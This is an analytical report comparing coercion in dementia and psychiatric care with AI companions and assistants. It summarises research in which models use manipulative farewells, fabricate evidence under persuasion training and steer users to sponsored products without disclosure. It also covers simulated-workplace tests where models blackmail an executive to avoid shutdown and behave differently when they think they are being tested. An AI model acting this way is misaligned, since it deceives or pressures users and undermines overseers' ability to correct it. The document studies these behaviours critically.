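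Competent people tell each other white lies all the time and mostly don't mind. A friend who praises a disappointing birthday present is being polite, and the person who asked usually knows what sort of answer to expect, as with the banter on the English wards. But someone who asks an assistant whether a mole looks dangerous wants to know. A model that plays a pirate at a user's request deceives nobody, because the user asked for make-believe.

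There is usually an alternative to telling either a lie or a painful truth. Redmalm and colleagues describe research by Pilnick and colleagues in hospitals, where staff eased distress by turning to another aspect of reality or by finding common ground within the patient's reality. For example, they could talk about a patient's children without saying where the children were. A language model can similarly acknowledge that a user is frightened without agreeing that the neighbours are poisoning the water. This is useful whether or not the user has dementia, so the assistant doesn't have to guess whether they do.

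### Companions for people with dementia

The excuse is stronger for an AI companion designed for one person with dementia. The family can tell the system about the diagnosis and what the person used to want. Redmalm and colleagues cite Jongsma and Schweda's argument that, because dementia is progressive, carers should ask what the person would have chosen while still able to decide. Someone newly diagnosed could say whether a companion may later pretend that a dead husband is on his way home.

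Language models also weaken one objection to robot animals. The Mental Health Foundation in Britain accepts some lies that follow the lead of a person with dementia, but it is sceptical of robot pets because they cannot follow a person's lead and instead impose a false reality. A conversational system can respond to what the person says. If a woman says she is waiting for a train, it can ask where she is going without having introduced the false belief.

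The same ability makes larger deceptions possible. In Taiwan, Huang and colleagues heard of staff who phoned a resident from elsewhere in the building, pretending to be her family and saying they were on their way. A companion with a synthetic voice could make that call every evening, sounding exactly like the resident's daughter and never forgetting the story or contradicting itself. That consistency might spare her some confusion, but the woman with the water-damaged house suffered from a story that everyone around her kept up consistently. If a lie occasionally breaks down, someone at least has a reason to reconsider it.

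It is also unclear whether the machine could tell the lie well. Murray and colleagues found that success depended on genuineness and validating the patient's emotions. Software can produce a warm voice, but their study involved only human staff, so it can't show whether a warm voice is enough. The companion might also mostly serve the institution. If it kept residents calm at dusk, a home might put fewer people on the evening shift, and a resident who had been asking for company would get a convincing substitute for it.

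A cautious design would limit the companion to untruths the family and staff agreed on in advance. Wards already do this in part. Most of the props that Murray and colleagues observed were in patients' care plans, as was calling the ship's engineer "Boss", but the blatant lies were not. For anything outside the plan, the companion could respond to the person's feelings and call a member of staff. It would also log each lie and the person's reaction, so a nurse or relative could stop any lie that was making things worse. The staff in *Care That Matters* all knew the false stories about each resident, but often nobody had written them down.

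## Persuasion and emotional pressure

Persuasion and emotional pressure are visible to the person being pressed, unlike distraction and white lies. A resident knows when a carer has asked her five times to wash. The Norwegian nursing-home scheme treats persuasion and interpersonal pressure as a single form, perhaps because one easily turns into the other.

### How giving reasons turns into pressure

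The first time a carer explains why a wash matters, she gives the resident a reason to consider. If the resident refuses and the carer repeats the same explanation, the resident learns only that the carer will keep pressing her. After enough repetitions, she may agree just to end the conversation.

Some of the nine Swedish staff interviewed for *Perceived determinants of the use of coercion* described wearing patients down in this way. All nine used persuasion, but they meant different things by it. One consultant in child and adolescent psychiatry negotiated, asking young patients whether they would accept half of what they wanted. Others used persuasion to get patients to agree to a decision that staff had already made for them. Some staff also thought that trying to persuade patients in an acute state wasted precious time, because these patients rarely respond. If they are right, repeating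 the reasons to such patients could work only by tiring them out.

Coaxing can also be slow. A Norwegian home-care worker, whom *Blurred lines* calls Ida, said she often needed two or three months before a patient would let her do anything, and that it could take a long time to get as far as combing someone's hair or changing a blouse. On one visit she stayed twice as long as planned while a patient talked about the two children she had lost. Ida's patients could refuse at every visit and had days in between to reconsider. Her colleague Elise was quicker, telling a patient, "I will not leave until you have eaten", and the patient started to eat. The only reason Elise had given for eating was that it would make her leave, and the researchers thought her words could count as a threat.

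The trust Ida builds also makes interpersonal leverage possible. A patient may accept a wash because she trusts Ida's judgement or because she doesn't want to disappoint her, and Ida may be unable to tell which. The Swedish staff seemed to use interpersonal leverage rarely, but that is by their own account, and a nurse can look disappointed without meaning to. Some of them deliberately kept parents out of disputes over treatment and played the "bad" enforcers themselves, so that the child could still see the parents as supportive.

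Appeals to guilt add the suggestion that refusing hurts someone. AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, can easily suggest this. Unlike care workers, they don't wash people or give them medication, so most of what they can ask for is attention, which the user withdraws every time a conversation ends.

### Goodbyes on companion apps

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when users try to leave a conversation. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching conversations for 60 common farewell expressions. These appeared in 23.2 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5 percent of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness app. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the most engaged ones. An app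 can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave, especially after a long conversation.

The researchers then audited six companion apps, collecting replies to 200 farewells on each. The language model GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock phrase such as "I think I'll log off now", although they call these "real farewells" in the abstract. Two researchers classified the companion's replies and agreed almost perfectly. They judged 59 percent of replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai, 13.5 percent on Chai and none on Flourish. The paper's reported average of 37.4 percent excludes Flourish, and the rate over all 1,200 farewells is about 31 percent.

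The table lists the six tactics. Their shares add up to 107 percent, presumably because some replies contained more than one. The care categories in the last column are an inference, since De Freitas and colleagues did not use them.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Example | Nearest care form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | 34.2% | "You're leaving already?" | Interpersonal pressure |
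| Emotional neglect | 21.1% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | Interpersonal pressure, through guilt |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 19.8% | "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | Interpersonal pressure |
| Fear of missing out | 15.5% | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | Diversion of attention |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 13.4% | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | None; closest to giving orders |
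| Ignoring the farewell | 3.2% | The companion carries on as if the user had not said goodbye | None; coded as "other" |

The "one more thing" message, or curiosity hook, is closer to diversion than to pressure because it shifts the user's attention from leaving to something the companion hasn't yet said. If the companion promises a selfie, the hook also resembles an offer. Despite its severe name, "physical or coercive restraint" resembles giving orders, which Lidz and colleagues included in their psychiatric list, except that here a fictional character gives the order. It isn't grey-zone restraint, because the user can still close the app.

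De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and Character.ai advertises millions of characters created by its users. A possessive reply may therefore reflect the choices of whoever wrote the character more than those of the company. The researchers treat the tactics as default behaviour because the tactics appeared after only four exchanges, but they acknowledge that they don't know whether the cause is training, developers' instructions or something nobody planned. People who choose a jealous character have arguably asked for jealousy, which is a reasonable defence of a jealous scene in a story. The defence is weaker when the user has said "I think I'll log off now", because that message is about the app.

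The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Flourish, which doesn't use these tactics, as evidence that they are a design choice. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without them, but not that the other companies chose them. Flourish also differs from the others in its business. It is a public benefit corporation, and it was the only one of the six that sold no premium add-ons at the time.

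### What kept people in the chat

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to send one of three farewells and received one of six replies at random. One reply was a plain goodbye, and each of the others used one of the first five tactics in the table. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

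People sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds after a plain goodbye, compared with 3.60 messages and 98 seconds after the curiosity hook. The other four tactics produced between 0.93 and 1.59 messages, all significantly more than the plain goodbye. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is so large partly because people hardly wrote anything after a plain goodbye. The hook kept people about 80 seconds longer. The hook also practically required a reply, since Jessie said she had something to say and then waited.

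Participants also rated how angry, curious or guilty the reply had made them feel, and how much they expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each effect came through each feeling. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hook. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time. This pattern fits people sending a quick retort. One participant told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Guilt and expected enjoyment explained none of the effects.

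This doesn't show that guilt is harmless. People mostly feel guilty towards those they are close to, and participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes, so the researchers had doubted that guilt would matter. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five-minute and fifteen-minute conversations. But the hook doesn't rely on a relationship, so this result is only weak evidence about tactics that do.

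The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant replied to one of the manipulative messages. In 75.4 percent of them, the participant restated the wish to leave. Many stayed polite while doing so (42.8 percent), including people whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm. One of these suggested talking again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Politeness seems to have given Jessie weak leverage even over strangers. The conversations in which participants restated their wish to leave are the closest the experiment comes to soft coercion, because those participants had said twice that they were going. The first goodbye is weaker evidence that they wanted to leave, since the researchers had told everyone when to say it.

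### What the tactics cost the company

In a final study, 1,137 people read a single farewell exchange on an imaginary app and rated on 100-point scales how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. The table compares these ratings with the behaviour of the people who chatted with Jessie.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages to Jessie | Intention to quit the app | Intention to criticise it |
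|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 70.0 | 62.1 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 73.8 | 67.3 |

Neediness and restraint also made people more likely to think the company deserved to be sued (31.0 and 37.4, against 16.6 for the plain goodbye). The hook did not differ significantly from the plain goodbye on any of these measures of risk, although participants recognised it as more manipulative. A company that tried out replies, kept those that retained users and dropped those that drew complaints could therefore end up with the hook, and regulators who relied on complaints would probably miss it.

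The people who gave these ratings had never used the app, and someone attached to a companion might react differently. Several participants in the Jessie experiment discussed it on Reddit without being asked. They called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive", and one said it reminded them of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left her.

### Leverage in longer relationships

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. When one woman wanted to break up with her Character.ai companion, it replied that it would kill itself if she left. This scared her even though she knew it wasn't a real person, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. She hadn't asked for this storyline. The companion had seemed a gentleman at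 first, but another user had modelled it on a mentally ill character from a book she didn't know.

Other cases were less dramatic. One companion kept asking a woman whether she really loved him, however often she swore that she did. A student who used ChatGPT as a companion mentioned that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once life got better, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Participants said they felt obliged to look after their companions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which draws on accounts relevant to teenagers, describes a user whose chatbot acted upset when they planned to be away. The user knew the chatbot was artificial but still felt responsible for it.

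Guilt may therefore matter after months with a companion, even though it explained nothing after fifteen minutes with Jessie. Interviews can't establish that guilt made anyone stay longer. Chen and Hiniker had no comparison group, recruited some participants because they had posted about their companions, and saw only the excerpts that participants chose to share. They also interpret some ordinary remarks harshly, such as when a companion told the student to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear about it that evening. They count this as coaxing, though many human partners would say the same.

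One of their cases connects pressure with revenue more directly than the audit does. A woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. She quickly used up her free daily messages while arguing, and then had to pay for more. The company earned money from these arguments, though the case doesn't prove that anyone designed them for that purpose.

No independent team appears to have repeated the farewell audit, and its percentages may be out of date. De Freitas and colleagues had finished it by 24 May 2025, when they ran the experiment with Jessie. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In December the company named a buyer for its app and AI models in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and its chief executive said that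 the platform would keep operating and that the new owner was committed to its safety standards. Chen and Hiniker's interviews suggest that companions still plead with users, but some participants were describing relationships that had already ended. A new audit of the same apps, with the same farewells, would be a fairly easy way to find out whether the percentages have changed.

### Training a model to persuade

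The audit could not show where manipulative replies come from. A model may learn them when its training rewards persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, published in October 2026, tests this with small language models acting as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor gets a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by another language model, that the defendant is guilty. The researchers trained the prosecutor by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries replies and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The reward was the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

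A judge model checked each trial for 42 persuasion strategies. The researchers classed 31 as aligned (acceptable), including evidence, logic and storytelling. The other 11, classed as misaligned, either distort the facts, with tactics such as false promises, or coerce, with tactics such as threats.

Training made the prosecutors more convincing and less honest. The smallest model raised a sceptical juror's belief in guilt, which started at 10 percent, by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points afterwards. The number of different misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than a quarter, and the number of invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. One of these was surveillance video from a pub, although the trials date from 1674 to 1913. The trained models also invented more when they played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had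 not been trained for.

The models used false information more often after training with a more reluctant juror. For the smallest model, the rate rose from 73 percent of trials after training with a juror who started out undecided to nearly all trials after training with a sceptical one. This resembles care staff putting more pressure on a patient who resists, though staff usually know they are doing it. The trained models became worse at recognising their own fabrications as false, so some of these were probably errors rather than deliberate deceit.

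The experiment also made lying unusually effective. The juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so it had little reason to doubt a surprising new document, whereas a human user might check. Honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, so the models could have improved without lying, but the reward did not favor honesty.

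The researchers tried several remedies. Listing the forbidden strategies in the prosecutor's instructions reduced their use by 6 to 14 percent before training, but the effect faded as training went on. The models sometimes noted a prohibition in their written reasoning and then broke it. Fine-tuning them first on clean examples helped more, but this effect also faded. Models trained to detect fabricated evidence did so almost perfectly, but the training hardly changed how they argued.

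Changing the reward worked better. Leaving out the formatting bonus, the new reward was

R = (b₃ − b₀) − 0.3 × n

where b₀ and b₃ are the juror's belief in guilt at the start and after the third turn, and n is the number of different misaligned strategies used. Suppose a prosecutor raises the belief from 0.10 to 0.90 with three misaligned strategies. The gain of 0.80 minus a penalty of 0.90 leaves −0.10. An honest prosecutor who reaches only 0.50 earns 0.40 and does better. With this penalty, the use of misaligned strategies fell by 55 to 57 percent, and by 60 to 72 percent in models that had first learned from clean examples written by a stronger model. Coercive strategies fell more than distortive ones. The models still became more persuasive, but by much less than without the penalty.

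The remedy depends on which strategies the list forbids, and the list is too lenient for companion apps. Reminding someone of past good times together, appealing to loyalty, setting time pressure and using negative emotions such as guilt are all classed as aligned, so a model might not be penalised for saying "Please don't leave, I need you!" Repeating a strategy also adds no penalty, because n counts each strategy once per conversation. A model that had made one threat could make five more without losing more reward. To discourage models from wearing someone down, a company would have to penalise each new attempt after a refusal, whichever strategy the model used.

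### When persistence respects a person

Persistence can be respectful. People change their minds for good reasons, and someone who drops an important subject at the first "no" may be giving up on the other person too easily. *Blurred lines* argues that coaxing often let home-care staff help patients without overriding their autonomy. This is convincing in Ida's case, because she took months, gave her patients time between attempts and accepted being sent away.

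The researchers also argue that coaxing isn't fully manipulation because staff do it for the patient's benefit. This argument is weaker, since a good purpose may excuse pressure but doesn't make it reasoning. Elise presumably also wanted her patient to be well fed. She differed from Ida in having announced that she would not accept a refusal.

Open argument respects a person only while they can still say no. It must also add something, such as a new fact, a better explanation or a change in circumstances. A carer can sometimes fairly repeat an old reason, because a patient who was exhausted on Monday may see it differently on Thursday. This doesn't justify an AI companion repeating its plea ten seconds after the user says goodbye, because nothing has changed in that time.

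Ida's patience also took up time she was supposed to spend elsewhere, and her patients could see this as a sign that she cared. An app needs very few resources to send another message, so users can't judge from its persistence whether staying would be good for them.

Most goodbyes don't call for an argument, because nobody needs a reason to stop chatting. The clearest exception is a user who says goodbye after hinting at suicide. A plain "take care" could then be the worst reply, and the companion may be right to ask the user to stay, more than once if necessary, citing the user's safety rather than its own supposed loneliness. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions otherwise let users leave and accept the end of a relationship gracefully. A companion could still say once that it enjoyed the conversation, as long as the user doesn't have to say goodbye twice.

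## Offers and threats

Offers and threats change a person's incentives. An assistant can give a customer a new reason to keep a photo-storage subscription by halving the price or threatening to delete the photos, whereas pleading leaves the price and service unchanged. The customer can weigh the new reason rationally, which is why many philosophers class serious threats as coercion rather than manipulation. But it can be hard to tell an offer from a threat, because "stay and we'll keep your photos" and "leave and we'll delete them" may describe the same arrangement.

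### Better or worse than what?

In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick compared each proposal with a baseline, which is how things would go without the proposal. An offer makes someone who accepts it better off than the baseline, and a threat makes someone who refuses it worse off.

Nozick took the baseline to be the normal and expected course of events, but "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. In one of his examples, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave predicts, but a threat if it is what morality requires, because the owner should not beat the slave at all. Nozick thought the baseline here should be the course of events the slave would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

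Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book on coercion relies more on rights. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) draw on both philosophers to describe coercion by AI systems. On their account, coercers use force, or threaten to leave someone with worse options than before, and have no independent right to do so. Ransomware, which locks people out of their own data until they pay, is a clear case. An online job service that demands sensitive personal information before it shows any openings is a harder one. As more employers advertise only there, refusing shuts the job seeker out of more jobs, even if the service's demand stays the same.

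Suppose an assistant gives full help with tax forms only to users who let the company keep and analyse their documents, and gives everyone else general advice. The table shows how whether this counts as an offer or a threat depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | What the user would have without the proposal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's service | Full help, with no data sharing | Threat |
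| The company's plans, which were to end full help for everyone | General advice | Offer |
| A contract the user has already paid for | Full help | Threat |
| A free account with no promise of full help | General advice | Offer |

The message on the screen could be identical in all four cases, so coders need the contract and the service's history as well as the transcript. The best baseline for judging companies seems to be what the user is entitled to, because under the other baselines a company could turn a threat into an offer by announcing a cut in service a few months ahead.

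People can also disagree about entitlement, but the law sometimes helps. Under the European Union's data protection rules, one factor in judging whether people consented freely is whether a company made its service conditional on data that the service doesn't need.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. Judged by what users are entitled to, this is probably an offer, because free users have paid nothing. Someone who remembers the free version without ads may still see it as a penalty for refusing them.

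### What psychiatric staff accept

The Swedish staff interviewed by Pelto-Piri and colleagues often used small inducements, such as an extra cigarette, a coffee or a walk, in negotiations over medication, and saw no problem with them. They thought it very problematic to use support or treatment as the reward. The baseline account explains the difference, because patients are already entitled to treatment.

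However, offering a patient coffee is not as harmless as it looks. Coffee and cigarettes are rewards partly because ward rules ration them, even for voluntary patients. An institution that controls ordinary comforts can restrict them and then return them one at a time as inducements. A company has similar power over an assistant's message limits, memory and speed.

Staff also found it hard to separate information from threats. When persuasion failed, some immediately raised the prospect of forced medication or involuntary admission. A patient may need to know that a doctor is considering compulsion, and keeping it secret could be worse. But the people who give this information may also influence whether it comes true.

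### Streaks and upgrades

Many apps reward people for coming back, for example with a streak, which counts how many days in a row someone has used the app. On the first day, the streak is a small reward for returning the next day. By day 200, the user may regard it as a possession, and a reminder that it will end at midnight works more like a threat. The company created the streak that the user is now afraid to lose, and can also sell protection for it. Duolingo, a language-learning app, lets learners use in-app currency to buy a "streak freeze" that covers a missed day.

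The stakes are small, and many learners want the pressure. An AI tutor or companion could make it stronger by delivering the reminder as a character the user is fond of, which would combine a penalty with interpersonal leverage.

The timing of offers for paid features raises a different problem. In January 2025, a group of advocacy organisations complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about Replika, a companion app. They alleged, among other things, that it promoted paid upgrades during emotionally or sexually charged parts of conversations. Such timing can have an innocent explanation, because people write a lot when they are upset and so may reach a message limit then. If the prompt appears after the same number of messages in a dull conversation, the company is enforcing a limit, but if it appears only once the user is upset, the company is exploiting the user's state.

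An upgrade offer made to a lonely user at two in the morning may contain no threat. London and Heidari point out that an offer can still be exploitative if its terms are unfair, even when it adds an option and the person accepts it freely and with full information. The baseline account cannot detect this because it tests only whether the person ends up better or worse off.

### Sponsored recommendations

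A sales commission is also an inducement, but it goes to the operator, not the user. An airline may offer a booking company commission on sponsored flights, while a traveller who books one may get nothing in return for the higher fare. Sponsored steering therefore usually reaches the user as persuasion, distraction or omission rather than as an offer.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 language models handle this conflict of interest. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. Its instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour those airlines. The user asked for a recommendation, and the model had two flights to choose from. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so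 in 83 percent of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers also varied the user's wealth and the rate of commission. They modelled the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight as

α + β × (c₀ − c₁) / w + γ × r × c₁

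where c₀ and c₁ are the prices of the ordinary and the sponsored flight, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The coefficient β measures how much the model responds to the cost to the user, γ how much it responds to the company's gain, and α its tendency to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of either. If the flights cost $600 and $1,300, the fraction multiplied by β is −0.5 for a user with $1,400 and −0.01 for a user with $70,000, so the same surcharge counts fifty times as much for the poorer user.

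Most models responded to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the size of the commission. The sponsorship itself may therefore have mattered more than the amount of money involved. However, some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly have increased the rate. Telling the models to consider only the customer's interests helped in many cases, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended the sponsored flight more often after this instruction.

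Another of their experiments comes closer to soft coercion, because the user had already chosen. The user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and the researchers counted how often the model brought up a sponsored alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time and GPT-5.1 in 88 percent of trials. The researchers found no false statements about the flights. But when models mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average, and concealed the price 21 percent of the time. A single mention of another flight could help a traveller who didn't know about it, but this one cost much more, and the user often didn't learn why the assistant had brought it up.

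*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0 percent for the open models and from 53 percent to zero for the OpenAI models. The request takes only about thirty tokens (short pieces of text), so it is an easy defence for users who think of it. It works because the assistant's list includes the cheaper flight, so it would not help if the assistant had searched only the sponsors' flights.

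The comparison table also does not solve the problem of harmful products. In another test, users described financial distress to an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest. The open models promoted a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts came from a keyword search, which would also have counted a warning against payday loans as promotion. Maier and colleagues estimated from 30 replies that this inflated the rate by less than 2 percent. Thirty replies are too few to establish such a low figure, but the result would be worrying even if the error were much larger.

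### What happens when people do the choosing

These tests record what models recommend, but a recommendation does harm only if someone follows it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked with one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. In two conditions they only placed these books first, and in the other three they instructed the model to persuade people to choose them.

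Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. They could also swap their book for a dollar, both before and after the researchers explained the experiment. In the table, "correctly identified" is the average share of a participant's guesses that were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified | Change in share keeping the book after the explanation |
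|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasion that the model had to conceal | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Talking with a model made little difference by itself; the large increase came when the model was instructed to persuade. The models praised almost every sponsored book, but the strongest predictors of people's choices were caveats about the other books and short, flat descriptions of them. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control which tactics a model used. If these tactics did affect choices, coders who look for exaggerated praise would miss much of the steering.

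Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are far from sufficient. Their evidence is slightly weaker than their conclusion, because they tested labels in a second study two weeks after the first and chose sample sizes to detect differences of around 10 points. The observed drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, but labels could still have a modest effect. Even so, more than half of the people who received a clear warning chose a sponsored book.

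Before the explanation, people who had met a persuasive model kept their book about as often as everyone else. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction, but the sponsored books were probably about as good as the rest, because the researchers had chosen them at random from a catalogue of popular titles. An advertiser with a poor or overpriced product has more reason to pay for promotion. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) similarly notes that, in studies of shopping agents, a model's choice of product does not measure how much the buyer benefits.

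### Advertising in today's assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear below the answer with a label, and OpenAI says they do not influence the answer. It shows them to adults on its free and cheapest plans, and keeps them away from topics such as health, mental health and politics.

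A conversation can still influence which advertisement appears. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction. OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes a second-price auction, in which the runner-up's bid determines what the winner pays. The auction is weighted by relevance, so a highly relevant advertisement can beat a higher bid. OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of three to five dollars per click. In February, it had said that it chose among advertisers by relevance and had not mentioned bids.

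Google also sells labelled advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google announced that these ads would expand to ten more countries and, in the United States, would also appear with follow-up questions.

If the companies keep answers and advertisements apart, ordinary use of these products is closer to the chat that only placed sponsored books first than to the experiments with persuasive models. The effect in that chat was small. This could change with Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* and began testing in September. A user can chat with one of these agents after clicking on an advertisement. The user has chosen to talk with a business, but the agent can argue for the product throughout the conversation, and in the book experiment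 labels did little to reduce the effect of a model that did this.

### Warnings, refusals and threats

An honest warning tells the user about a consequence that does not depend on whether the speaker wants the user to comply. The photo-storage agent's reminder to download photos within thirty days is an honest warning. The company controls the deletion, but the customer agreed to it in the terms, and the agent would have reason to mention it even if the company were happy to lose the customer. An agent that says it will delete the photos the same night threatens a loss that the company has no right to impose.

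In a conditional refusal, the system withholds its own help until the user does something. For example, an assistant may refuse to change a password until the user confirms an email address, which protects the user. Since August 2025, some of Anthropic's Claude models have been able to end a conversation as a last resort if a user is persistently abusive. A warning beforehand may sound like a threat, although the user has no claim to continue the abuse and can start a new conversation.

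A refusal to help becomes a threat when the system owes the user that help or has made the user depend on it. Suppose an agent is moving a family's photos to another service. Halfway through, it says it will finish only if the user upgrades. The photos are now split between two services, so the user is worse off than before the agent started. Stating this condition at the beginning would have made it an ordinary offer.

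Coders also need to check whether the system could carry out what it says. An agent that threatens to delete photos it cannot access is bluffing, so its message is a deception as well as a threat. The user may feel just as frightened as by a real threat, and the label should not depend on whether the bluff succeeds.

### Blackmail in simulated workplaces

The best-known examples of language models threatening people come from simulations. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84 percent of the runs. Dassanayake and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that models are increasingly willing to manipulate people.

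A month later, Anthropic published a similar test of sixteen models from several companies. Each model managed a company's email, where it found evidence that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Nobody had instructed them to do it. Telling the models not to behave this way reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

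Critics object that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers supplied a secret, a deadline and very few other ways to prevent the shutdown, so a model trained on fiction might have just continued a familiar plot. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation was artificial and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. But the critics' explanation doesn't easily account for one result. When asked to consider whether it was in a test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in only 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This doesn't settle the matter, because a model's written conclusions may not reveal what drives its behaviour. Nor can the percentages be used to estimate how often blackmail would happen in an ordinary office.

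Anthropic reported that its models from autumn 2025 onwards almost never blackmailed anyone in these scenarios. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents in simulations to coerce other agents. They found coercion harder to elicit than persuasion or deception, and less effective in most settings.

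The targets in the blackmail tests were not users asking for help. The target was also a third party in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an Anthropic model made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. In the care categories, the person under pressure is the one receiving care, but an agent acting for a user may pressure somebody else. For instance, a user's agent might threaten a hotel with a bad review unless it gives a refund. The user would benefit and might never find out how the agent got the money.

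### Threats against ordinary users

There is very little evidence that AI systems threaten ordinary users to make them comply. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened several people who were testing its limits, in at least one case with exposure. The chatbot had no evident means of carrying out the threats, and Microsoft responded by shortening conversations. Companion apps provide a few more cases, such as a character that told a woman it would kill itself if she left. These incidents show that threats occur, but not how often.

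Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid open threats. A threat is easy to recognise, and a customer can show a screenshot to a journalist or a court. In De Freitas and colleagues' study of farewells, the replies that sounded most controlling also made people most inclined to quit the app. A discount or a streak carries less of this risk.

The risk could grow as people give agents more access. An agent that reads someone's mailbox and makes payments for them has the private information and the practical means to carry out a threat, which the Bing chatbot lacked. The blackmail scenarios are unrealistic in many ways, but it is realistic that a mailbox would contain something its owner wants to keep secret.

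## Defaults, friction and missing options

A low chair, a table pushed against a resident or a call bell out of reach is enough to create grey-zone restraint, even if staff say nothing. Participants in *Interdisciplinary Perspectives on Restraint Use in Aged Care* also described staff taking the cushions out of deep armchairs and tucking sheets in tightly. One care worker said a resident might sit alone in a locked wheelchair for half an hour after dinner because everyone was busy putting other people to bed.

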